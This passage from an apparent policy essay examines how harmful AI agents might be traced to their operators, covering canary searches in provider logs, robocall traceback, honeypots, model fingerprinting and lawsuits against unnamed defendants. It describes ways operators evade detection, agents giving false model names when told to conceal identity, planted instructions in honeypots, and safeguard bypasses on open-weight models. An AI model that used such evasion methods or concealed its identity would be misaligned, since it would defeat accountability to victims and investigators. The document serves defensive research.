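A provider could delete logs quickly by default and preserve the relevant ones when somebody reports harm. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain data needed to assess compliance with the AI Act. But the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a victim who wants to sue would need another legal route. Preserving logs after a report also fails if the provider deletes them before the victim complains.

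Legal process can restrict who sees the logs that remain. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identifiable records only when someone shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. Having the provider search its own logs would reduce disclosure further. The shop could submit the abusive message and when it arrived, and the provider could preserve the matching session without showing the shop anyone else's conversations. Neither safeguard stops a thief from copying all the stored logs.

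Storing less information addresses that risk more directly. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed for the check. A model provider could, for example, delete conversations after 30 days but keep the time, the account and a hash of each outgoing message for six months. If the shop supplied the exact text of a message, the provider could hash it and look for a match, though a single changed character would make the search fail. Someone who stole the hashes could test guesses at short messages, and the hashes couldn't show what the operator had asked the agent to do. Even so, this seems a better default than keeping every conversation for six months, because the provider could still identify the account while exposing much less about everyone else.

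## Tracing an agent through its model provider

A model provider can search its log for a harmful message if the victim supplies the exact text, but an agent may do harm by telephone or by loading web pages and leave no text to search for. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that places a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent can read it. A hosted agent sends what it reads to the model, so the canary should appear in the provider's log alongside a customer account.

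### The canary protocol

Suppose an agent keeps sending abuse to a shop and reads the shop's replies. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The shop reports the agent to an authorised party, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, which puts a canary into the next reply.
2. The authorised party records when the agent read the reply and adds a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
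3. It sends the canary and this time window to every participating model provider.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks the ones that match. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account, or give the authorised party a list of candidates to pursue through legal process.

The narrow window keeps the search manageable, because the provider has to check only the sessions running at that moment. The authorised party never sees other customers' conversations, and ordinary operators don't have to register or label their agents.

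Planting the canary is simple when the agent accepts messages. Otherwise the authorised party has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent that harasses one person will probably return to that person, and one that is breaking into a company's computers one by one will probably try the next machine. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and there is nothing for a search to find.

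MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, read GitHub comments and often replied to them. Someone could have put a canary in a comment, but several providers would have had to search for it because the operator switched between them. The protocol would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who received a single false tip from an agent that had no reason to return.

### Exact text and meaning

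An exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call lexical, is a string that the provider can find with an ordinary text search. Their example is the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain the same code. An existing passage can also work as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the time window. A victim could therefore submit a message that the agent had read before anyone thought of tracing it.

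In the researchers' tests, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes don't reach it, even when the operator isn't hiding anything. Speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, a browsing agent may discard part of a page, and a long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary. Codes in visible text and filenames survived more often than codes in hidden parts of a page.

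A meaning-based canary ("semantic" in the paper) is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. It remains when the wording changes, so the provider looks for it with a classifier, a program trained to estimate whether a text has that property. One property is not enough to identify an agent, since many callers are angry, for example, so the authorised party plants several at once.

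It starts with a list of $n$ candidate properties, draws a set $K$ of $k$ of them at random and keeps the draw secret. If $F(s)$ is the set of properties that the classifier detects in session $s$, the session matches when

$$|F(s)\cap K|\ \ge\ m$$

With $k=5$ and $m=3$, for example, a session matches if the classifier finds at least three of the five planted properties. Lowering $m$ makes it more likely that the agent's session still matches when the agent drops some properties or the classifier misses them, but it also matches more innocent sessions.

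The researchers had a language model suggest candidate properties, checked how often each occurred in 500 ordinary items, and kept the moderately common ones. A very rare property would look planted, and a very common one would be weak evidence of who had read it. A list of 30 allows 142,506 sets of five, so an operator who knows the whole list may still not know which set to look for.

### Three tests

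Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based canaries in three settings:

- **Conversation.** A small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 12-turn conversations about everyday requests. The list contained 30 habits of writing, and the researchers compared 180,000 marked conversations with 180,000 unmarked ones.
- **Web.** They planted properties in pages drawn from a set of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used about 200,000 other pages as the unmarked comparison.
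- **Cyber.** An agent running on another small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, attempted 15 purpose-built hacking exercises. The false positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions.

With five planted properties, the results were:

| Test | Threshold $m$ | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

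The true positive rate is the share of marked items that the search found, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly matched. Both rates depend on the threshold. Requiring all five properties on the web cut the false positive rate to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages.

Recovery fell when the simulated operator tried to evade the search. When the operator did not know the list of properties, recovery was 96.2% on the web, 92.9% in the cyber test and 83.1% in conversation. When the operator knew the list, it was 93.9% on the web, 71.4% in the cyber test and 19.2% in conversation. The conversation result is a serious weakness because scams and harassment happen largely in conversation. Planting more properties helps, and with nine planted and a threshold of four, the search recovered 47% of the informed operator's conversations.

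Evasion also made the agent worse at its task. In separate cyber runs with six or seven planted properties, the informed operator's agent solved fewer than half as many exercises as an agent that did not try to hide. A criminal might accept that loss of performance more readily on an easy task, such as sending insults, than on a difficult intrusion.

The paper notes several limits. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marks easier to detect, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. They also chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed. With only 150 unmarked cyber sessions, one extra false match raises the false positive rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The true positive rate of 96.4% comes from an even smaller sample, 27 of 28 marked sessions, and is compatible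 with a real rate anywhere between about 82% and 99%.

The web test scored single pages, but a real agent may read dozens of pages in one session, and each adds properties that could match by accident. Unless the provider can isolate what the agent read at the right moment, the false positive rate for whole sessions could be well above 10.6%.

### Innocent sessions that match

A false positive rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a provider has to apply it to every session in the window. Chocron and colleagues do not work through the consequences for an investigation, so the following calculation applies their measured rates to a hypothetical 10,000 unrelated sessions. In the conversation setting, one search gives

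$$10{,}000\times 0.015 = 150$$

wrong candidates, plus the right one if the search found it. A candidate picked at random from that list has less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

The authorised party can repeat the process with a newly drawn set of properties and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two rounds are independent, about two wrong candidates remain:

$$10{,}000\times 0.015^2 \approx 2$$

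The right session survives both rounds about 93% of the time. The other settings need more rounds:

| Setting | Wrong candidates after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web | 1,060 | 112 | 12 |
| Conversation | 150 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Cyber | 360 | 13 | 0.5 |

These numbers grow in proportion to the number of sessions. A provider with a million sessions in the window would have 15,000 wrong candidates after one conversation round and about 225 after two.

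The second round may help much less than this, because an ordinary session that contains many of the listed properties tends to match whichever set the authorised party draws. Suppose 3% of sessions are like that and each matches half the time, while the rest never match. The average false positive rate is still 1.5%, and the first round still gives 150 wrong candidates, but the second round removes only half of them, leaving 75.

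The cyber results suggest that such clustering is real. At the chosen setting, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of the 28 listed properties in an unmarked session, or 22.5%. If detections were independent, a random set of seven would include at least five detected properties in only

$$\sum_{j=5}^{7}\binom{7}{j}(0.225)^j(0.775)^{7-j}\approx 0.8\%$$

of unmarked sessions. The researchers measured 3.8%, nearly five times as much. The sample is small, but the gap points towards some sessions being rich in properties and others poor. The authors themselves make no general claim about false matches, because how often each property occurs does not determine how often they occur together.

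A stricter threshold is one way to reduce false positives. With nine properties planted and six required, the false positive rate for conversations was 0.20%, which would leave 20 wrong candidates in 10,000, though the search missed 21% of marked conversations. Waiting several hours between rounds should also help, since most unrelated sessions will have ended. But the agent may also have started a new session by then, so the provider would need to compare accounts instead of sessions.

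The best check is probably to search the candidate sessions for the harmful act itself. If one of 150 sessions also contains the abusive message that the shop received, the provider has a much better reason to choose that session than its rank on the list. Software could run this search before any employee reads 149 innocent customers' conversations.

None of this helps if the agent's provider did not take part. The other providers would still find accidental matches, and every candidate would be wrong. The same is true if the operator runs a downloaded model at home. A provider should therefore be prepared to report that it found no convincing match, even when one session ranks first.

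### When the provider notices first

Sometimes a provider finds the account without a canary, before any victim complains. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company's Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of the work and targeted about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, as National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports.

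Unlike in most of the cases so far, Anthropic started with the accounts and had to find the victims. Knowing the accounts, including any name on a billing record, did not settle who was behind them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Providers continue to find misuse this way. The malware library Malpedia lists Anthropic's espionage report and a later report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, which it tags with 37 labels for separate groups. Such reports count only the misuse the company found, so readers can't use them to estimate how much it missed.

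This route probably works best for large operations whose purpose is obvious from the model's inputs and outputs. A provider has many more chances to notice a campaign against 30 organisations than to notice an agent that insults one shopkeeper. A single provider may also see only part of an operation. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

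### How phone companies trace robocalls

US phone companies already run a system for tracing illegal robocalls across many firms. These calls often pass through several companies, and the number on the recipient's screen may be false. In 2024, a political robocall with an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice displayed the number of someone who had nothing to do with it.

The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, coordinates the searches. The FCC, which regulates US telecommunications, registers one such group and requires it to be a neutral third party. FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) sets out the procedure:

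1. Someone refers a suspicious call. This may be a phone company, a law enforcement agency, a call-analysis firm or an organisation that the callers are impersonating.
2. The group checks that the source is credible, that the traffic appears fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and that the case justifies the effort.
3. It contacts the company that delivered the call, which looks up the company it received the call from and enters the name in a secure online system.
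4. That company does the same, and so on back along the route, until the group reaches the company where the call began or a dead end.
5. The group may then refer the caller, and any company that helped, to federal or state authorities.

In the early days, investigators needed a separate subpoena for each link. Since 8 January 2024, every domestic phone company has had to answer a traceback request within 24 hours, whether it comes from the FCC, law enforcement or the registered group. In a letter to the FCC, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) gave its results for the first year under that deadline:

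| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average number of links | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks in which the originating company warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |

If every company used its full 24 hours, an average trace would take about five days. Finding the company behind the agents on the German wiki took 103 days. This comparison favours the phone system because the five days exclude the time before someone recognises a suspicious call, whereas most of the 103 days passed before anyone recognised the agents.

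Punishment is much less reliable than tracing. The FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the Biden robocalls. He had not paid by that December, when the FCC referred the penalty to the Justice Department. According to the FCC, neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties under the robocall law that year.

Traceback's effect on the number of calls is also unclear. Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, about 1% fewer than in 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. That total includes lawful calls. Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID fell by 46% between 2020 and 2024, but the agency introduced call blocking and other measures in the same period, so the decline can't be attributed to traceback alone.

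Callers have adapted by exploiting the least careful companies. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that tracebacks turned up 30 or more new phone companies a month, and that some registrations used stolen identities. The Industry Traceback Group has seen more companies claim that they can't find a traced call on their networks. The FCC can remove uncooperative companies from a database they must be listed in to access the phone network. In 2026 it said it had removed nearly 1,400 companies the previous summer for deficient filings.

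Even a completed trace may end at an account with no identifiable person behind it. In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the FCC says that some companies do too little to know their customers, which makes it harder for police to identify criminals. It considers requiring these companies to collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second phone number from customers before providing service. Model providers that accept customers with little more than an email address and a payment card would have the same problem.

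### What could carry over to agents

Each phone company knows which company passed it the call. A website can't identify an agent's model provider this way, because the provider never connects to the website. A canary can link the two, and investigators could then trace the agent one company at a time. If the provider's customer is a software company, that company can look up its own customer, and so on until investigators reach the operator.

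A visitor's internet address can also start a trace, because it leads to a hosting company. Under a 24-hour rule for hosting companies, a neutral coordinator could have asked who was renting the Azure addresses behind the German wiki edits and learned the answer within days.

Phone tracebacks work partly because providers are required to respond. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) says that tracebacks "only work if providers respond". The canary protocol assumes that providers are willing to respond but does not legally require them to.

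### Who may ask for a search

Letting anyone request a canary search would invite abuse. A company could plant a canary in an email to an anonymous critic's agent and then claim to be a victim. Chocron and colleagues would restrict requests to authorised parties with a legitimate reason, and have providers verify, record and limit them. They leave open who would authorise a platform's abuse team, or a smaller body acting for victims. The robocall system offers a workable answer, since victims and police can both bring cases to one neutral group that screens them.

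OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers only requests from government bodies. In the United States it requires a warrant or equivalent for the content of conversations, and at least a subpoena for other user information, except in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. A request must also "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". This requirement conflicts with the purpose of a canary search, which is to find an account that nobody can yet identify.

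OpenAI also promises to notify users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional. The canary protocol relies on the provider keeping the request secret from the operator, so police would probably need a court order forbidding notification. Otherwise an evasive operator could shut down the agent and delete its files.

OpenAI has nevertheless complied with a warrant based on text instead of a name. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a US investigation into child abuse websites. A site administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and quoted distinctive prompts and responses. Investigators obtained a warrant for the account that had produced them, the first known federal warrant of its kind. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. The quoted text served the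 same purpose as a planted canary.

Pfefferkorn considers a false match very unlikely in that case because the quoted responses were long and specific. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had searched for a particular street address could cover an arsonist, party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Searching for an exact-text canary resembles the ChatGPT warrant. A meaning-based search that returns 150 candidates is closer to the street-address warrant, because police would have no individual reason to suspect most of the people on the list.

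US courts have not settled how far police may go with such searches. In *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), police had asked Google which phones were near a credit union around the time of a robbery. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining this location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests the decision may also affect warrants to identify everyone who entered particular search terms. A police request to check every AI session in a time window would raise much the same question.

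Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that investigators already need a warrant to obtain prompts and responses under the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on access to such records. She urges AI companies to refuse overbroad searches and cites Google as a warning. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, and the company eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. If model providers responded to broad searches in the same way, investigators could no longer carry out narrow searches either.

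A platform that only wants the abuse to stop can ask the provider to suspend the account without disclosing who holds it, but the shop would not learn whom to sue.

### Wrongful matches and adoption

The evidence a provider needs should depend on what it intends to do. A weak match may justify preserving a session's log for a few weeks, since that does little harm to an innocent customer. Suspending an account can stop a small business from working, so the provider should first find the harmful act in the matched session. Giving police a name requires stronger evidence still. Chocron and colleagues similarly want evidence thresholds to reflect the consequences of a mistake, and a review before anyone acts on a match.

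Even an exact text match may come from a person who pasted the canary code into a chatbot. Placing the code in a private reply to the agent rather than on a public page avoids most of these false positives.

Even when a model provider finds the account an agent used, the account holder may not be the operator, because someone else may have broken into the account. In about 7% of the robocall tracebacks completed in 2024, the phone company reported that someone had broken into its customer's systems or account, according to the Industry Traceback Group. Some of those customers may have invented the break-in. A model provider would have to expect the same claim and check it against login records before treating the account holder as the operator.

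No model provider appears to have adopted the canary protocol. The researchers tested it only on their own agents and datasets, not on a provider's live service, so its performance on real customer traffic is unknown. Providers could probably start with exact-text searches, because these need little new technology and produce few accidental matches. The searches would mainly catch careless operators, such as the shopkeeper with the misconfigured price monitor.

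Robocall traceback began as a voluntary industry effort. Congress gave it formal status through the TRACED Act of 2019. Bercu (2025), who directs the Industry Traceback Group, called that change "indispensable" in testimony to the House of Representatives. Model providers could also start voluntarily, by agreeing on a common request form and a neutral body to screen requests, before any legislature sets a deadline for answering them.

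## Finding operators who avoid identification

The canary protocol works only if a model provider has a log to search. An operator can avoid creating one by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a private machine. If the agent also shows no identifier, investigators have only its behaviour and the traces it left with other services.

### How capable downloadable models are

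In December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index of AI ability. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368.

The lag seems to be longer for breaking into computers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.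 In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3, using different tests.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but other evidence supports their findings. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of open-weight models. Once a model is public, its developer can't monitor or withdraw private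 copies, or ban the people using them.

The strongest of these models are too large for an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who wanted to run it would have to rent the hardware, and the rental company would have a record of the customer.

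Smaller models leave no such record. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year. If that trend has held, a good home computer can now run a model about as capable as the best of late 2025. An agent can send insults or flood a website with requests using a much less capable model.

### Was it an agent at all?

Some researchers have used honeypots, decoy servers that have no legitimate users, to look for AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one they built at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They hid instructions addressed to a language model in the server's welcome message, files and command outputs. One instruction was to enter the command "cat8193".

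An ordinary attack script can't understand such an instruction, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type a reply. Reworr and Volkov's own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as a potential agent if it followed the instruction and as a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly.

Researchers ran the honeypot on ten internet addresses for about three months. It recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and they classified eight of these as potential agents. One visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed the instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds, and they thought it was probably a person.

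Reworr and Volkov did not measure an error rate. With about eight million interactions, a test that wrongly flagged one in a million would produce eight false detections, as many as they found. Scripts are unlikely to cause many false detections, because they would have to carry out an unusual request by accident. Curious people are a more likely cause. The timing test should exclude most of them, but it can't exclude scripts, since most of the automated attacks also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

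The honeypot also missed any agent that ignored the planted instructions, so eight is not an estimate of how many agents visited. The count is weak evidence about late 2026 too, because the models and the number of people using them have changed.

Newer models respond differently to planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against a decoy server with a message that asked each agent to report which model it was. In 30 runs, none gave its real name. Every agent recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it, and many warned their operator that the server was a trap. The agents still sent something to the address in the message 27 times. Planted instructions may therefore still help to detect software that can read them, though they may also alert its operator.

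Honeypots probably catch more careless operators than evasive ones. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues to look for, and 19% when it didn't.

### What a model fingerprint can show

Fingerprinting identifies software from characteristic features of its behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that release passwords and keys only after the visitor completes what looks like routine paperwork. The visitor must name its model and write short texts, such as a note explaining a planned change. The researchers compared these texts with samples from 15 known models, which differ in wording and in the details they include.

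The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model on two of the services:

| Evidence | Tool server | Change-approval desk |
|---|---:|---:|
| The name the agent gave | 88% | 90% |
| Its writing | 45% | 54% |
| The name if plausible, otherwise the writing | 91% | 92% |

A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers identified in 92% of runs which of four kinds of scaffolding an agent used, partly from how long the agent waited for a slow reply.

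Agents often gave false model names even when nobody had told them to. They named a model 16,925 times, and 7,854 of those names were wrong. Many of the wrong names belonged to models no longer in service. The researchers therefore discarded names that agents often give falsely and accepted the first plausible name that remained.

When the researchers did tell agents to conceal their identity, the agents gave their assigned false name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The writing alone still identified the model in 77% of these runs. The combined method's accuracy recovered to 79% once the researchers accepted a name only if they had writing samples from that model.

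Even a method with 90% accuracy can often be wrong when it names a rarely used model. Suppose its errors are spread evenly across the other 14 models, and one model is used in only 1% of attacks. In 10,000 attacks, the method would correctly name that model 90 times and wrongly name it about 71 times, so only 56% of those identifications would be right. An attacker may also use a model outside the 15, in which case the closest match in writing style will be wrong.

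Websites can look for similar patterns without a decoy. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the model behind a browsing agent from the order and timing of its actions, without using internet addresses. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies the agent product instead, using its connections, web requests and browser behaviour. *FP-Agent* records typing, scrolling and mouse events during tasks such as booking a flight.

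None of these methods identifies an account. If the fingerprint matches a closed model, investigators know which provider to ask first, which would make a canary search much easier. An open-weight model could be running at any of several hosting companies or on a private machine. Two attacks that use the same model and scaffolding may have the same operator, but the match is weak evidence if the combination is popular.

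### From the software to a person

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015), divide attributing an intrusion into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators use technical evidence to establish how it happened. At the operational level, they work out what the attacker was doing overall and what kind of attacker would do it. At the strategic level, they decide who was responsible, what the motive was, and what response would be appropriate. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty that also depends on the political stakes, and they reject the idea that it is either solved or impossible.

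In a 2026 case, Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacker who used an agent built on the Hermes scaffolding and the DeepSeek model. The agent accidentally exposed its operator's entire working directory by starting a file server in the wrong place. The team found session logs, target lists, passwords for AI services and a command history.

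The logs gave Unit 42 unusually good tactical evidence. It could see which model was making decisions and follow the agent as it gave up on one kind of target, searched for another and tried again. None of the agent's attacks succeeded, but the hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

At the operational level, the team concluded that the hacker, who attempted to attack more than 460 targets, was mostly an opportunist. An agent makes it harder to infer motives from targets, because the choice of target may reflect the model's reasoning rather than the operator's motives. In the recovered session, DeepSeek chose which software to attack after comparing programs by how widely they were used and how serious their flaws were. Someone who saw only the victims might have attributed that choice to the operator's interests. The manual attacks were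 more revealing, because the hacker returned to one Malaysian government body over several days.

Unit 42 only partly answered the strategic question. It published two aliases and concluded, partly from the hacker's GitHub activity, that this was a Chinese-speaking person in the city of Zhuhai. It did not publish a legal name or say that anyone had ordered the attacks. The best evidence came from the agent's mistake, just as the best evidence in the drone cases came from drones that crashed. Without that mistake, the victims would have had far less evidence.

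The hacker's agent called DeepSeek's own hosted service for its main model instead of running a private copy, even though DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Those calls should have created provider records, though police outside China might struggle to obtain them. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This supports Chocron and colleagues' expectation that malicious operators will often choose hosted models for convenience. One case can't show how common that choice is, particularly since operators who host their own models are harder to discover.

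### Contacts with the ordinary economy

An operator with a private model may still need a server, a web address, a payment method or an account on the platform where the agent acts. Each leaves a record with a company that has some information about its customer.

| Contact | What the record may show | Where the trail may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing or hosting | Payment details, login addresses | A reseller, or a customer whose server someone broke into |
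| Domain name | The holder's name and contact details | False details |
| Payment | A bank or card account | A stolen card or an intermediary |
| Platform account | Email address, phone number, login history | A stolen or borrowed account |
| Home internet connection | The subscriber's name and address | A shared connection or an infected computer |

Investigators need only one good lead. If an operator had five such contacts, and each independently had a 20% chance of revealing a name, the chance that at least one did so would be

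$$1-(1-0.2)^5\approx 67\%$$

The real chance is probably lower for an evasive operator, because someone who hides carefully when renting a server is likely to be careful about payments too. But the agent may make its own mistakes, as the exposed directory showed, and its operator may not be watching.

Companies differ in how much they must know about their customers. Laws against money laundering generally require banks to check customers' identities. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify the holder's contact details, and to answer justified requests for them within 72 hours. Many websites ask only for an email address.

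### Identity checks on computing customers

The United States has considered making cloud companies check their customers as well. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to write rules for this, and the department proposed them in January 2024. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as names, addresses and means of payment. The department had not adopted a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. The new administration then revoked a separate order that was the basis for another part of the proposal, which would have required companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

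In "Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers" (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose a narrower scheme that concentrates the checks on customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This keeps the burden off most customers, but an agent's operator would normally fall far below the threshold, because running a trained model takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.

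A limit based on the memory needed to run a model would suit agents better. The companies would have to check the identity of anyone renting enough hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3, while someone renting a small web server could remain anonymous. Many of the customers checked would be universities and businesses with no intention of attacking anyone, though most presumably pay under their real names already.

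An evasive operator can get around such checks by renting from a country without them, using a stolen identity or going through a reseller that doesn't ask questions. US phone companies already face all three problems with robocalls. Checks also carry the same risks of data theft and lost anonymity as agent identifiers. A rule that covers only foreigners still requires companies to establish that their other customers are not foreign.

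Even an accurate register would be useful only after investigators had linked the agent to a particular server. If smaller models keep matching larger ones within a year, the checks will cover a given level of ability only until a model with that ability can run on a home computer. The checks could delay the spread of untraceable agents and catch careless operators, but they give little reason to expect that investigators will find an evasive one.

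### Planted clues and hijacked agents

An operator who expects an investigation may leave evidence that points to someone else. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained technical features associated with a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that one of the most persuasive features was forged. In 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of Russia's GRU over the attack.

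The value of a clue therefore depends on how hard it would be to fake. A username or a model's stated name takes no effort to invent. The language an agent writes in used to be somewhat better evidence, but a language model can write fluent comments in a language its operator doesn't speak. A payment record that matches a login history at another company is much harder to forge, because the forger would have to control both. In the German wiki case, too, the best evidence was a sequence of events that an impersonator could not have arranged.

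A genuine trail can also lead to someone whose account or server was used by a thief, or whose agent obeyed instructions planted by a stranger. That person is also a victim, but may share some of the blame if they ignored obvious warnings.

In the Unit 42 case, the exposed directory contained the hacker's own keys for AI services. Anyone who found the directory could have used those keys, so tracing any later harm to the hacker's accounts would be weak evidence that the hacker caused it.

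Investigators can test for a hijacking by looking at what came before the harmful act. A login from an unfamiliar place suggests stolen credentials. If the agent was doing ordinary work until it read a particular page and then abruptly changed its behavior, the page may have caused the change. Investigators should also examine the operator's original instructions and compare them with the model provider's copy where one exists.

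Some defenders have built decoys that break into the attacker's machine. This could produce much better evidence of the attacker's identity than a model fingerprint. Pasquini and colleagues consider such methods generally unsuitable because they can amount to hacking back. If the attacking agent is running on a hijacked server, the defender would be breaking into another victim's computer.

### How to express confidence

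US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for uncertain judgements, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015). "Likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Analysts separately state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, such as the quality of their sources. Under the directive, they must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

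People investigating agents could use the same terms and judge each question separately. They might find it almost certain that an agent acted, likely that it used a particular model, and very likely that it ran on a certain customer's server, but have no basis for naming the person who controlled it. If they said only that they had attributed the attack "with high confidence", readers would not learn that this person was still unidentified.

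Separate judgements also stop uncertainty from disappearing as the links accumulate. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that an agent used a certain server, 90% sure that they have the right customer if it did, and 90% sure that this customer was in control if both are true. Each judgement is "very likely", but the probability that the customer ran the agent through that server is

$$0.9^3\approx 73\%$$

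which is only "likely". That may justify asking the hosting company to preserve its records or questioning the customer, but it is too weak to justify publishing the customer's name.

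## Who answers when no operator is found

US courts generally let a victim sue an unknown operator under a placeholder name such as "John Doe" and then use subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence, to identify the operator. If the search fails, the victim can recover money only from somebody else, such as the model provider, the host, the account holder or a compensation fund.

### Suing an unnamed defendant

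Suppose an agent publishes a blog post that falsely accuses a New Jersey dentist of billing dead patients. She does not know who operates the agent, so she proceeds as follows:

1. She saves a copy of the post and asks the blog's host to preserve its records.
2. She files a defamation complaint against John Doe. New Jersey gives her one year from publication.
3. She asks the court to let her subpoena the host for the account's email address and login addresses.
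4. The login addresses lead to a company that rents out servers. She subpoenas it for the customer's name. If the customer is a software company that runs agents for others, she subpoenas that company too.
5. She replaces John Doe with the real name and tries to prove her case.

If each subpoena takes six weeks, the software company receives one after 12 weeks. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it has deleted the relevant ones by then. She could not have asked the company to preserve them because she didn't know it was involved.

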